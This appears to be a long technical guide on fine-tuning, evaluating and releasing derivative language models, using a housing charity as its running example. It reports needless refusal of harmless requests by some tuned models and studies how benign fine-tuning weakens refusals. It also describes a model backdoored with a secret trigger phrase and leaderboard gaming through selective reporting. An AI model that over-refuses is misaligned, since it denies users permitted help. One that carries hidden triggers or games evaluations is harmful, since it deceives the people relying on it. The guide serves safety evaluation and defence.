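| Consilience | No figure published by Lidin and colleagues | Approved participants | Not clear |
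| Covenant-72B | At least 70 | Anyone with the hardware | Paid in cryptocurrency |

INTELLECT-1's acknowledgements list 26 contributors. About five are recognisable companies, such as Hugging Face, and most of the others are usernames, so perhaps 20 individuals took part. At least eight of INTELLECT-2's 18 contributors had already taken part in INTELLECT-1, and two appear to be Prime Intellect's own researchers.

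Hardware explains much of this. Each site in INTELLECT-1 needed eight H100 chips, which would cost about $16,000 for the 42-day run at $2 per chip per hour. Covenant-72B required eight of the newer and more expensive B200s. Although Covenant-72B paid participants, an average of only 17 sites contributed to each round, and the team had to extend its training schedule because participation was lower than planned. INTELLECT-1's training also became unstable when four of its 12 sites dropped out at once, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint.

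### Where the projects stand in 2026

Prime Intellect has moved away from donated computing. It trained INTELLECT-3, a model with 106 billion weights, on 512 Nvidia H200 chips, and outsiders contributed tasks with graders instead of hardware. No later INTELLECT model seems to have appeared. The company raised $130 million in July 2026 and has over 6,000 customers for its computing and training services, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026). Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026) report in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* that people have downloaded the company's coding agent, one of its latest products, more than 300,000 times since August. To rewrite the agent's code, they ran over 2,000 copies of it on GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, rather than on an INTELLECT model.

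The state of Psyche, Nous Research's network for training models together, is less clear. Lidin and colleagues described Consilience as an ongoing run in March 2026, but a finished version doesn't seem to be available. For its recent Arete-27B, a model tuned to reinforce Western values, Nous Research found it more practical to download an existing model and fine-tune it. *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) explains that the company started from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B.

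## Testing whether the new version is better

A fine-tuned or merged model is not always better than the model it came from, so the builder has to compare the two. It is best to decide how to compare them before training starts, because afterwards it is tempting to keep only the tests that went well.

### A test plan

The housing charity could plan its tests like this:

| What to test | How | Result needed |
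|---|---|---|
| Replies to tenants | 500 new emails, with each reply marked right or wrong on the tenant's rights | A clear gain |
| General abilities | Public tests of knowledge, maths and exact instructions | No fall beyond a set limit |
| Human preference | 200 pairs of old and new replies, unlabelled and in random order, judged by caseworkers | No clear preference for the old replies |
| The 4-bit file | All of the above again | The same |

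The 500 emails have to be new because the charity may have used its earlier held-back emails to decide when to stop training, which would make the score on those slightly too high. The charity should test the old model with the best prompt it can find, since a better prompt might achieve as much as the tuning did. It also needs to test separately whether the model refuses harmful requests.

The test plan should cover general abilities because tuning can damage them in unexpected places. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that the pretrained Llama 3 70B scored 19.7 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while the instruction-tuned version scored 4.9. Random guessing scores 0 on that scale.

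### How large a gain has to be

A test score is an estimate, because another 500 questions would have given a slightly different one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing each score with its standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the model's true ability on questions of that kind. For a model that answers 70% of 500 questions correctly:

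standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205

If the original model scores 70% on 500 questions, the standard error is about 2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, so it runs from about 66% to 74%. If a tuned model scores 71% on a separate set of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points, so the 1-point gain is very little evidence that the tuned model is better.

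Giving both models the same questions helps, because some questions are hard for both and no longer add noise to the comparison. Suppose the results are:

| | Tuned model right | Tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 325 | 25 |
| Base model wrong | 30 | 120 |

Only the 55 questions on which the models differ matter for the comparison. They are 11% of the total, and the gain *d* is 0.01:

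standard error = √((0.11 − *d*²) / 500) = 0.015

The interval for the gain now runs from −1.9 to +3.9 points, which is narrower but still includes zero. At this rate of disagreement, it would take about 4,200 questions for the interval around a 1-point gain to exclude zero, or about 16,000 without pairing.

The human comparison has the same problem. With 200 judgements, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so caseworkers would have to prefer the new replies about 57% of the time before the charity could be confident they were better.

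A test made up of related questions is less informative than one with the same number of unrelated questions. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 maths problems in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German. Miller found that allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, and that the standard error tripled on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical testing pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) presents a free Python library for paired and grouped comparisons.

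Models also answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. If the questions range evenly from easy to hard, averaging two answers to each cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. Averaging more answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds, so any larger reduction requires more questions.

None of these calculations accounts for luck in training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tuned a small Llama model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one copy complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%. A builder publishing one file needs to test only that file, but someone who claims that a dataset or method improves models should train several times.

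### Testing the quantized file

A quantized model can have the same accuracy as the original and still behave differently. Suppose rounding the weights turns 20 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right in a test of 500 questions. The score stays the same even though 8% of the results have changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that these flips are usually almost balanced, so they barely affect accuracy.

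*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) separates the number of flips from their direction:

quantized score = original score + *v*(2*f* − 1) / *N*

Here *v* is the number of flips, *f* is the share of them that are improvements, and *N* is the number of questions. With 40 flips in 500 questions, the score is unchanged if *f* is 0.5 and falls by 1.6 points if *f* is 0.4.

Many quantizers publish the KL divergence between the original and quantized models instead. In the same experiments, KL consistently predicted how many answers would flip, but predicted the direction only for some tasks and levels of quality. A low KL is therefore reassuring, but if it is high, the builder has to count the flips. According to *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), tokens with near-zero probability can also distort KL at very low precision.

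### Contamination

Contamination means that a model was trained on the test questions, or on something very close to them. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes how this happened to Soofi S, an open model for both languages. Its developers had meant to train on paraphrased training questions from 25 public benchmarks. GPQA has no training questions, but its only set of questions is labeled "train", Hugging Face's default, and the team's program selected data by label. So paraphrased GPQA questions went into the training data in both German and English.

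The team did not notice the paraphrased and translated GPQA questions in its training data, because the GPQA score rose gradually, from 32.3 to 43.4, and the score on an uncontaminated coding test also rose, by 18.3 points. Users found the questions by reading the published dataset soon after the release. The team withdrew its GPQA scores and now searches its training data for word sequences that also occur in its tests. That search finds copies but may well miss paraphrases and translations. A builder can better protect against this by writing some test questions privately and never publishing them.

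### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face started its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023, after its researchers failed to reproduce other groups' published scores. It ran every submitted model through the same tests on its own hardware, so a hobbyist could get a fair comparison with Meta's models for free. More than 2 million people visited the leaderboard in about ten months, according to Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*.

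Builders soon learned to raise the scores. One contributor to xxyyy123's forum thread *Brainstorming* listed the largest gain that any fine-tune of Mistral 7B had made on each test: 35.3 points on GSM8K (school mathematics), 30.6 on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), but only 1.1 on MMLU. Some of the gain in mathematics was probably real, since GSM8K, unlike TruthfulQA, comes with separate training questions that anyone may use.

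Users in the thread *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* traced part of the problem to two popular preference datasets that contained TruthfulQA questions. LeoScorpius was trained on one of them. Trinity merged LeoScorpius with other models, go-bruins came from Trinity, and GreenNodeLM contained go-bruins. The later builders may never have seen a test question, but each merge of high-scoring models passed the contamination on. Hugging Face tested the suspected models, confirmed the contamination and flagged them. The accusation against SOLAR was mistaken, because its makers had used a copy of the data from which Ai2 had removed the questions.

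Hugging Face also hid merges by default on its Open LLM Leaderboard. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, the builder gate369 complained of reaching first place several times with models that most visitors never saw. A Hugging Face employee replied that nobody could tell what data a merge of merges contained, and that after a few rounds of merging, a model's test results often didn't carry over to real use.

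In June 2024 Hugging Face switched its leaderboard to six harder tests, including GPQA. It had tested over 11,000 models by the time it retired the leaderboard in March 2025. When announcing the retirement, burtenshaw recommended specialised leaderboards run by others. One builder replied angrily that people who trained their own models now had nowhere to compete. The complaint seems fair, because the replacements mostly rank well-known models or cover a single kind of task.

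### Chatbot Arena and selective reporting

Chatbot Arena shows visitors answers to their prompt from two unnamed models and asks which answer is better. It turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another beats it about 64% of the time.

In April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 ranked highly on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard with a different version from the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators, who called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants before the launch. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. To demonstrate this, the team entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models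 ranked between them.

LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company can exploit that noise by entering twice and keeping the better result.

The size of the advantage is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation, and estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes arrive. The lower figure is more plausible for a model that stays on the leaderboard, because votes cast after a variant is chosen aren't biased by that choice. The ranking is most inflated on launch day, when it gets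 the publicity.

LMArena and Singh and colleagues also disagreed about how much of the Arena's data goes to open models. LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9% instead. The gap depends mostly on whether open-weight models count as open. Singh and colleagues estimate 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% together. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, but LMArena has an interest in the dispute too. LMArena promised to mark the scores of some heavily pre-tested models as provisional until those models had 2,000 fresh votes.

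Small builders make the same mistake when they choose among their own checkpoints. If ten checkpoints are equally good, and any two disagree as often as the models in the paired example, the best of them will beat the average by about 1.6 points through luck. The published score should come from questions that weren't used to choose the checkpoint, as with an evolutionary search for merges.

### Judge models and answer formats

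A model can earn higher scores from a judge model without improving broadly. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data that included conversations from the Arena. As the Arena's share of the data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 fixed prompts scored by a judge model, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from matching the judge's preferences and how much came from training on similar prompts.

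Length bias is more clearly documented, for example in the Olmo 3 preference data. Builders can check for it by comparing the lengths of winning and losing answers. They should also show the judge each pair in both orders, and have people judge about a hundred of the same pairs without seeing its choices.

The program that runs a test can distort the score even more. The Soofi S team at first cut off every answer at the first blank line or after 1,024 tokens, which often removed the end of a long calculation. Under these rules, Soofi S scored 9.8 on a set of 500 mathematics problems. When the team removed the blank-line rule and set the limit to 4,096 tokens, the same model scored 79.4. The Open LLM Leaderboard also once cut off GSM8K answers at a colon, and some capable models scored 0.

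Such faults are particularly misleading for derivative models. If tuning makes a model put a blank line before its answer, its score may collapse even though its mathematical ability hasn't changed. Reading twenty complete outputs from each model usually reveals the problem.

### What builders use in 2026

InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes a system that Hugging Face launched in February to spread out the work of testing models. Each benchmark hosts its own leaderboard and collects scores from the models' pages. A file specifies how to run the test, and the site keeps a history of every change. This makes a doubtful score easier to challenge, but the builder has to pay for the computing that the old leaderboard supplied free.

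Most builders can run the same public tests with EleutherAI's evaluation harness, the free program behind the old leaderboard. Some companies keep their questions secret. *Challenging Human-Level Models* gives the example of Vals.AI, which wrote private tests for finance and law. Secrecy makes contamination less likely, but outsiders can't check whether the questions are good.

### When to accept a change

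Before testing, the maintainer should set the smallest useful gain on the target task and the largest tolerable loss on each protected ability, for example 2 points. Then:

1. Accept the change if the target gain is large enough to be useful, its 95% interval is entirely above zero, and the interval for every protected test is entirely above −2.
2. Reject it if the target interval is entirely below the smallest useful gain, or if any protected interval is entirely below −2.
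3. Otherwise, test on more questions. If that isn't possible, keep the old version.

The quantized file and the human comparison also have to pass. A test with 50 questions will rarely show a significant loss, so "no significant loss" on the protected tests isn't enough. Comparing the old model with itself is a useful check on the whole procedure, because the results should show no difference.

Suppose a German community uses Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, and someone proposes replacing it with Soofi S. Soofi S isn't derived from Nemotron, but it has the same design, so their scores can serve as a before-and-after comparison. The community wants better German and considers a gain of 3 points useful. The intervals assume that the team used the standard full-size tests. They don't pair the two models' answers, which would require the results for each question.

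| Test | Questions | Nemotron | Soofi S | Change | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German proficiency (target) | — | 73.7 | 88.8 | +15.1 | Above 0 | Pass |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 12,032 | 51.6 | 51.4 | −0.2 | −1.5 to +1.1 | Pass |
| Minerva 500, mathematics | 500 | 64.0 | 79.4 | +15.4 | +9.9 to +20.9 | Pass |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 1,319 | 86.5 | 86.1 | −0.4 | −3.0 to +2.2 | Undecided |
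| HumanEval, coding | 164 | 72.2 | 73.8 | +1.6 | −8.0 to +11.2 | Undecided |
| LBPP, coding | 161 | 38.1 | 31.0 | −7.1 | −17.5 to +3.3 | Undecided |

The German gain is large enough to confirm with 50 questions. Pairing would probably settle the GSM8K result, since the interval would shrink to between −1.9 and +1.1 points if the models disagreed on 8% of the questions. Pairing wouldn't be enough for coding, where confirming that the score hadn't fallen by 2 points would take about 1,400 problems even if the models disagreed on only 15% of them.

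The community should therefore keep Nemotron until it has a larger coding test. The LBPP result is a particular reason for caution because the test was designed to avoid contamination, and it is the only one of the three English coding tests on which Soofi S did worse. Chance could explain the difference, but so could training on questions like those in the older tests. The drop isn't visible in Soofi S's English average, which rose by 0.6 points. A community that never writes code could reasonably leave coding off the protected list if it decides before seeing the scores.

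## Checking and restoring safety after tuning

After tuning, the housing charity's model may write better replies but also be more likely to help a landlord forge an eviction notice. This can happen even if all 5,000 training emails are harmless. Tests of usefulness won't reveal the problem, because they contain no harmful requests.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B, for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests before and after tuning and had GPT-4 rate the replies. The share of replies rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally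 weakened safety more. Refusals about malware, fraud and political campaigning weakened more than others.

Newer models have the same weakness. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, training each version on 1,600 harmless examples. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

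How much tuning weakened refusals depended heavily on the training data. On the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 adapters, by a median of 22 points. Medical exam questions weakened them in none, and school mathematics in only three, all based on OLMo 2 13B. Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than training an adapter did. The original Llama 3.1 8B answered 0.7% of harmful requests. After training on general instructions or code, it answered 34% to 59% with an adapter and 54% to 84% with full fine-tuning.

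### Forgotten or overridden

Tuning may weaken a model's safety by reducing its ability to recognize harmful requests. Alternatively, the model may still recognize them but become more likely to comply, because every training example answers the request immediately. Qi and colleagues suggested both forgetting and a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but measuring the refusal rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

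Cao and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. They trained it to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied it unchanged to the tuned versions. It took readings at the end of the request and again just before the answer began. They measured how well it separated the two groups as:

separation = (average score of harmful requests − average score of harmless requests) ÷ spread of scores

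At the end of the request, the separation in every tuned model was 97% to 113% of its original level. Just before the answer, the median was 38% for models with weakened refusals and 87% for the rest.

Llama 3.1 8B responded differently to a request for instructions on robbing a bank depending on its tuning data. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is the average harmful one, the request scored 1.02 just before the answer in the original model. After training on Alpaca, the request scored 0.52 and the model complied. After training on school mathematics, it scored 1.01 and the model still refused.

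The tuned models therefore still seem to recognize harm, but that recognition leads to refusal less often. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the model, which would explain why safety is easy to lose but possible to recover. However, a probe can detect information in a model without showing whether the model uses it. On requests from other sources, the models with weakened refusals also kept only 84% of the separation at the end of the request, so some forgetting may have occurred too.

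Fraser and colleagues found that tuning weakens refusals mostly because of the new answers in the data, rather than the act of training. They had a small Llama model answer the questions in the similar datasets Alpaca and Dolly, and then trained it on its own answers. This weakened refusals far less than training on the datasets' answers did.

Safety can also decline faster as a run goes on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked how far harmless training moved a model's weights towards those of an unsafe version. In Qwen3 8B, the weights drifted quickly at first, while an automatic safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then fell below 1, even though the drift was slowing. In Cao and colleagues' runs, by contrast, 9 of the eventual 22 points of damage came in the first 25 of 200 steps. A builder who wants to stop training before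 the damage occurs therefore has to test several checkpoints.

### What a single safety score is worth

Fraser and colleagues tested 150 checkpoints on 440 harmful requests. Fine-tuning on the datasets' answers always weakened refusals, but the amount varied between near-identical runs. The most extreme cases were two copies that answered 73% and 82% of the requests. The researchers describe their two starting models as instruction-tuned but link to the pretrained versions, so the models may have had little safety training to lose.

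Some of the variation came from training and some from how the models generated answers. At the temperature the team used for most tests, a model generates its words partly at random. One tuned model refused a request for racist abuse in one run and fulfilled it in another. A higher temperature made the Llama models slightly less safe on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones.

Cao and colleagues always took the most probable token, which removed the randomness in the answers. Even so, three runs that differed only in random seed were typically 5 points apart and sometimes as many as 26. In four of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds crossed the 10-point threshold for weakened refusals and others didn't.

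A safety score therefore applies only to the model file and setting that were tested. If the charity corrects a few emails and retrains, it can't reuse the old score.

A model's total safety score can also hide weaknesses in particular categories. Fraser and colleagues' test has ten requests in each of 44 categories. If a model refuses all ten requests about fraud, its true rate of answering such requests could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it refused 30 out of 30, that limit would fall to about 10%. Since tuning damages safety more in some categories than in others, a builder needs more test requests on the harms that matter most for the product.

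### Safety in public derivatives

Published derivatives have more varied histories than models tuned for an experiment. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) collected 2,688 derivatives of four models with one to two billion weights. They kept the 1,298 model cards that contained relevant keywords, then used a language model to judge what each card documented.

| The card documents | Cards | Share of all derivatives |
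|---|---|---|
| The task | 1,067 | 40% |
| The training method | 1,060 | 39% |
| The dataset | 362 | 13% |
| Safety intentions or measures | 147 | 5% |

Even 147 is too high a count of the builders who tried to protect safety. Some of the model cards that the study describes individually count as documenting safety because they say that the model no longer refuses requests.

Han and Takahashi then evaluated 14 models on 15 benchmarks, comparing 12 of them with the other two, the original instruction-tuned models. The table shows the average difference from the original in points, where negative values are worse.

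| | Eight Llama models | Four Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Answering harmless requests | +2.6 | −20.1 |
| General ability | −9.5 | −9.2 |

The Llama column exaggerates the effect of tuning. One of its eight models is the pretrained Llama, which never went through Meta's instruction tuning. Two others were probably tuned from it, because their weights in the layer the study measured differ from the instruction-tuned model's by 18.3%, the same as the pretrained model's. Without these three, the average loss on harmful requests shrinks to 0.9 points, and the remaining models are 5.6 points better at refusing to help with cyberattacks.

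The main problem in the Qwen models was needless refusal. After one was tuned to call software functions, it became 18 points better at refusing harmful requests but 30 points worse at answering harmless ones. A test that included only harmful requests would have shown a clear improvement.

These figures are rough. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so the averages don't describe derivatives in general. Their three judge models all agreed on only 22% of answers.

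### Protecting safety during training

A builder who controls the training can start with the data. Wang and colleagues score each example by the change it would make to the weights if the model trained on it alone:

risk = similarity to the unsafe direction − similarity to the safe direction

They add this up over the model's tables of weights. When they ranked the examples in Dolly by risk and trained Qwen3 8B on groups of 1,000, the model trained on the riskiest group answered 71.3% of harmful requests, compared with 2.6% for the safest group. Scores computed on the 8-billion-weight model also worked for one with 32 billion weights, where the figures were 28.9% and 2.0%.

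The main results cover only safety, so it is unclear how much usefulness a builder would lose by dropping risky examples. The method also needs a gradient for every example and two reference versions of the model, one of them unsafe. This is more work than most small groups will want.

A simpler method is to mix in safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals. When Qi and colleagues added 500 of them to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5's rate of the most harmful replies after tuning fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% before tuning. Adding 1,000 did no better.

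Alssum and colleagues got much larger improvements from continual learning, the study of how to train models on new tasks without losing old ones. They compared six methods:

- **DER** replays safety examples and penalises the model for moving away from the original's raw token scores, which the builder saves before training.
- **A-GEM** checks each update against safety examples and removes any part that conflicts. If the task calls for a change of (3, −1) and safety calls for (0, 1), the second entries conflict, so the update becomes (3, 0).
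- **Refresh Learning** also replays safety examples, but first makes the model unlearn less important information.
- **LwF** needs no safety examples. It keeps the model's internal states on the new data close to the original's.
- **MagMax** merges the safety-trained and task-trained models, taking the larger change for each weight.
- **EWC** penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety.

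The table shows results for Llama 2 7B after training on harmless data. Lower is better for harmful requests answered, and higher is better for task scores.

| Method | Harmful requests answered after mathematics | Mathematics score | Harmful requests answered after coding | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 66.0% | 24.8 | 46.4% | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0 | 0.5% | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6 | 0.4% | 20.7 |
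| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0 | 0.0% | 20.1 |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4 | 4.3% | 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8 | 9.3% | 14.6 |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8 | 8.7% | 8.5 |

The three methods that use stored safety examples did best, losing at most 3 points on either task. They needed only 250 safety examples alongside 5,000 mathematics examples.

An outsider may not get results as good as those of Alssum and colleagues, who gave a pretrained model safety training on 10,000 examples and later replayed some of the same examples. Safety training this brief is probably easy to lose, which may explain why tuning on mathematics did so much more harm in their tests than in Cao and colleagues' tests. It is probably also easy to restore with the original data. Someone tuning Qwen doesn't have Alibaba's safety data and has to use a substitute.

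The safer models also refused more harmless requests. The team measured this only in a separate experiment, in which 10% of the training data was harmful. After training on mathematics, DER reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 76.7% to 2.3%, but the model wrongly refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 1.3%. Simply mixing in safety examples reduced harmful answers to 5.8% and lowered the mathematics score by 1 point, but the team didn't report wrongful refusals for this method.

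LwF appears to avoid the problem, with 3.0% wrongful refusals. But in all three tasks, its rate of harmful answers is the same to one decimal place with clean and contaminated data, which looks like a copying error. When the harmful share of the data rose to 20%, LwF's rate of harmful answers jumped to 55.6%.

DER's stored examples were all refusals, which may be why it became overcautious. The charity could add 250 examples to its 5,000 emails. Half would pair harmful requests with refusals, and half harmless requests, such as how to kill mould, with helpful answers.

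### Patching a finished model

People who download someone else's derivative often have no training data, so they need a repair that works on the finished weights. Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter (SDA) compares the base model's internal states on harmful and harmless prompts and uses the difference to make a small adapter that makes the derivative more cautious. For the small models, this takes one or two minutes on a single chip, and the same adapter fits every derivative of that base model.

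They compared it with two earlier patches. RESTA adds a task vector for safety to the weights, and SafetyLock adjusts the model's internal states while it runs. The table shows the average change in points for the eight Llama models.

| | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing to help with cyberattacks | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without a patch | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
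| SDA | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 |

SDA improved refusals of harmful requests the most, but RESTA was the only patch that didn't add needless refusals. Neither made the models safe, since even with SDA they answered about 41% of harmful requests. The models already scored so low on general ability that the tests could hardly detect further damage.

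The trade-off was clearer on larger models. On four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B, SDA raised the score for refusing harmful requests by 5.6 points but lowered the score for answering harmless ones by 7.6 and general ability by 2.5. Three of the eight small Llama models also got worse overall, despite the average gain. The evidence for the safety gain is fragile, because using one judge instead of three could turn the gain into a loss.

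The harmless prompts used to make the adapter also matter. Han and Takahashi first took them from tests of needless refusal and general ability. Three models had got worse overall, and one of these improved by 0.5 points when ordinary Alpaca instructions were used instead.

### Filters around the model

A filter checks the request, the reply or both, and blocks anything it classifies as harmful. It doesn't change the weights, so it can't damage the model's other abilities, but it can block harmless requests.

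Cao and colleagues' probe could serve as a filter that takes little compute, because its reading at the end of the request still works after fine-tuning. Setting the threshold is harder. With the threshold from the original tests, the probe caught only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from new sources, and it wrongly flagged 1% to 6% of harmless requests written to look harmful. The probe that reads the state just before the answer caught 97% to 99% but wrongly flagged 47% to 83%. These figures are for the original models. A builder would need to set the threshold using requests like those the service receives.

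Another option is a separate guard model, such as Llama Guard 3, which Alssum and colleagues used to judge answers. It has 8 billion weights and would take about 4 gigabytes at four bits per weight. Either kind of filter protects people who use the charity's website, but not people who download its model and run it without the filter.

The charity has its own training data, so retraining with safety examples is the best first step, with a filter as a second layer. A patch makes more sense for a derivative whose maker can't be reached or didn't keep the data.

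### A before-and-after test

The test should compare the tuned model with its original on harmful requests, on harmless requests that sound dangerous, and on the task itself:

1. Choose the requests and set the limits before training. Keep test requests out of the safety examples, and include some from the product's own subject.
2. Run both models with the system prompt, template and temperature that users will have. If the temperature is above zero, repeat the test about five times.
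3. Sort answers into refusals, safe alternatives, compliance and nonsense. Use two judge models from different families, and have a person read the answers on which they disagree, plus a sample of the rest.
4. Calculate a paired 95% interval for the change in harmful answers and another for needless refusals. Accept the model only if both are entirely within their limits and the task score still meets its target.
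5. Repeat the test after retraining, merging, patching or quantizing.

Suppose the charity allows a rise of up to 3 points in each kind of error and gets these results:

| | Original | Tuned | Tuned with refusal examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, of 400 | 8 | 60 | 12 |
| Harmless requests refused, of 400 | 20 | 14 | 52 |
| Correct replies to tenants, of 500 | 350 | 400 | 395 |

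The ordinary tuned model fails because the share of harmful requests it answers rises by 13 percentage points. Adding refusal examples reduces that rise to 1 point. If the model newly answers eight harmful requests and newly refuses four, the interval for the rise runs from −0.7 to +2.7 points, so the model passes the test on harmful requests. But the share of harmless requests it refuses rises by 8 points. If it newly refuses 36 harmless requests and newly answers four, the interval for this rise runs from 5 to 11 points, so the charity should reject this version too. The training data for the next attempt should include more harmless requests with helpful answers.

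A model can pass a safety test and still contain a planted trigger. Qi and colleagues made a model that gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2% of harmful requests, but to 63.3% when a secret phrase was added. Anyone building on a stranger's derivative model therefore also needs to know who made it and what data went into it.

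## Deciding what to release

Once the housing charity's model passes its tests, the charity has to decide whether to publish the weights or only let people use the model through its website. The base model's developer faced the same decision earlier, with more at stake, because its choice determined what others could build.

### Five forms of access

| Form of access | What outsiders can improve | What they can inspect | What the developer can still do about misuse |
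|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | Prompts, document retrieval and tools around the model | Answers | Monitor use, add filters, ban users, fix or withdraw the model |
| Tuning through a service | The model's behaviour, using their own examples | Answers before and after tuning | All of the above, and screen the training data |
| Gated weights | Anything that further training, merging or quantization can change | Weights and internal states | Choose who gets a copy |
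| Open weights | The same, with no need for approval | The same | Set licence terms and publish a better version |
| Weights, data and code | Also the training process itself | Also the documents behind a fault | The same as for open weights |

When customers tune a model through a provider's service, they upload examples and use the tuned model online, but never receive its weights. The provider can test each tuned model before making it available. It needs to, because GPT-3.5 refused fewer harmful requests after being tuned this way on harmless examples.

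Gated weights go only to approved applicants. Meta released its first LLaMA model this way in February 2023, and a copy was circulating publicly about a week later. Gating therefore delays wider access and lets the developer know who received the weights first, but after a single leak, anyone can get them.

Publishing the data as well helps outsiders find mistakes, as it did when users found the test questions in Soofi S's training set. A developer that has removed dangerous documents from its data should publish only the cleaned version.

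A developer can also move from one form of release to another. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and planned to publish the weights at the end of the month. During a period of hosted use, a developer can see how people misuse the model and still change its release plans, although two weeks is a very short time for this.

### What outsiders gain from the weights

Some safety research is impossible without the weights. Cao and colleagues had to read tuned models' internal states to show that the models still recognised harmful requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute relies on open weights for some of its own work on model transparency, according to its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* At three leading AI conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones,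 according to 凤凰网's account of Hugging Face's fall report. That count covers papers on every subject, so it shows how much researchers depend on open weights but does not measure how much safer their work has made AI.

Privacy is a more immediate benefit for the charity. Tenants write about debts, illnesses and violent partners, and a model on the charity's own computer can answer their messages without sending those details to a supplier.

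Open weights also help people whom companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, so a group can benefit from open tools without giving away its data. In East Africa, farmers diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal, whereas a hosted service would need a connection.

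Depending on a hosted model can be risky because the provider may withdraw it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its Claude models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A business running its own copy of an open model would have kept its access. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) links the government's restrictions to businesses' growing interest in open models.

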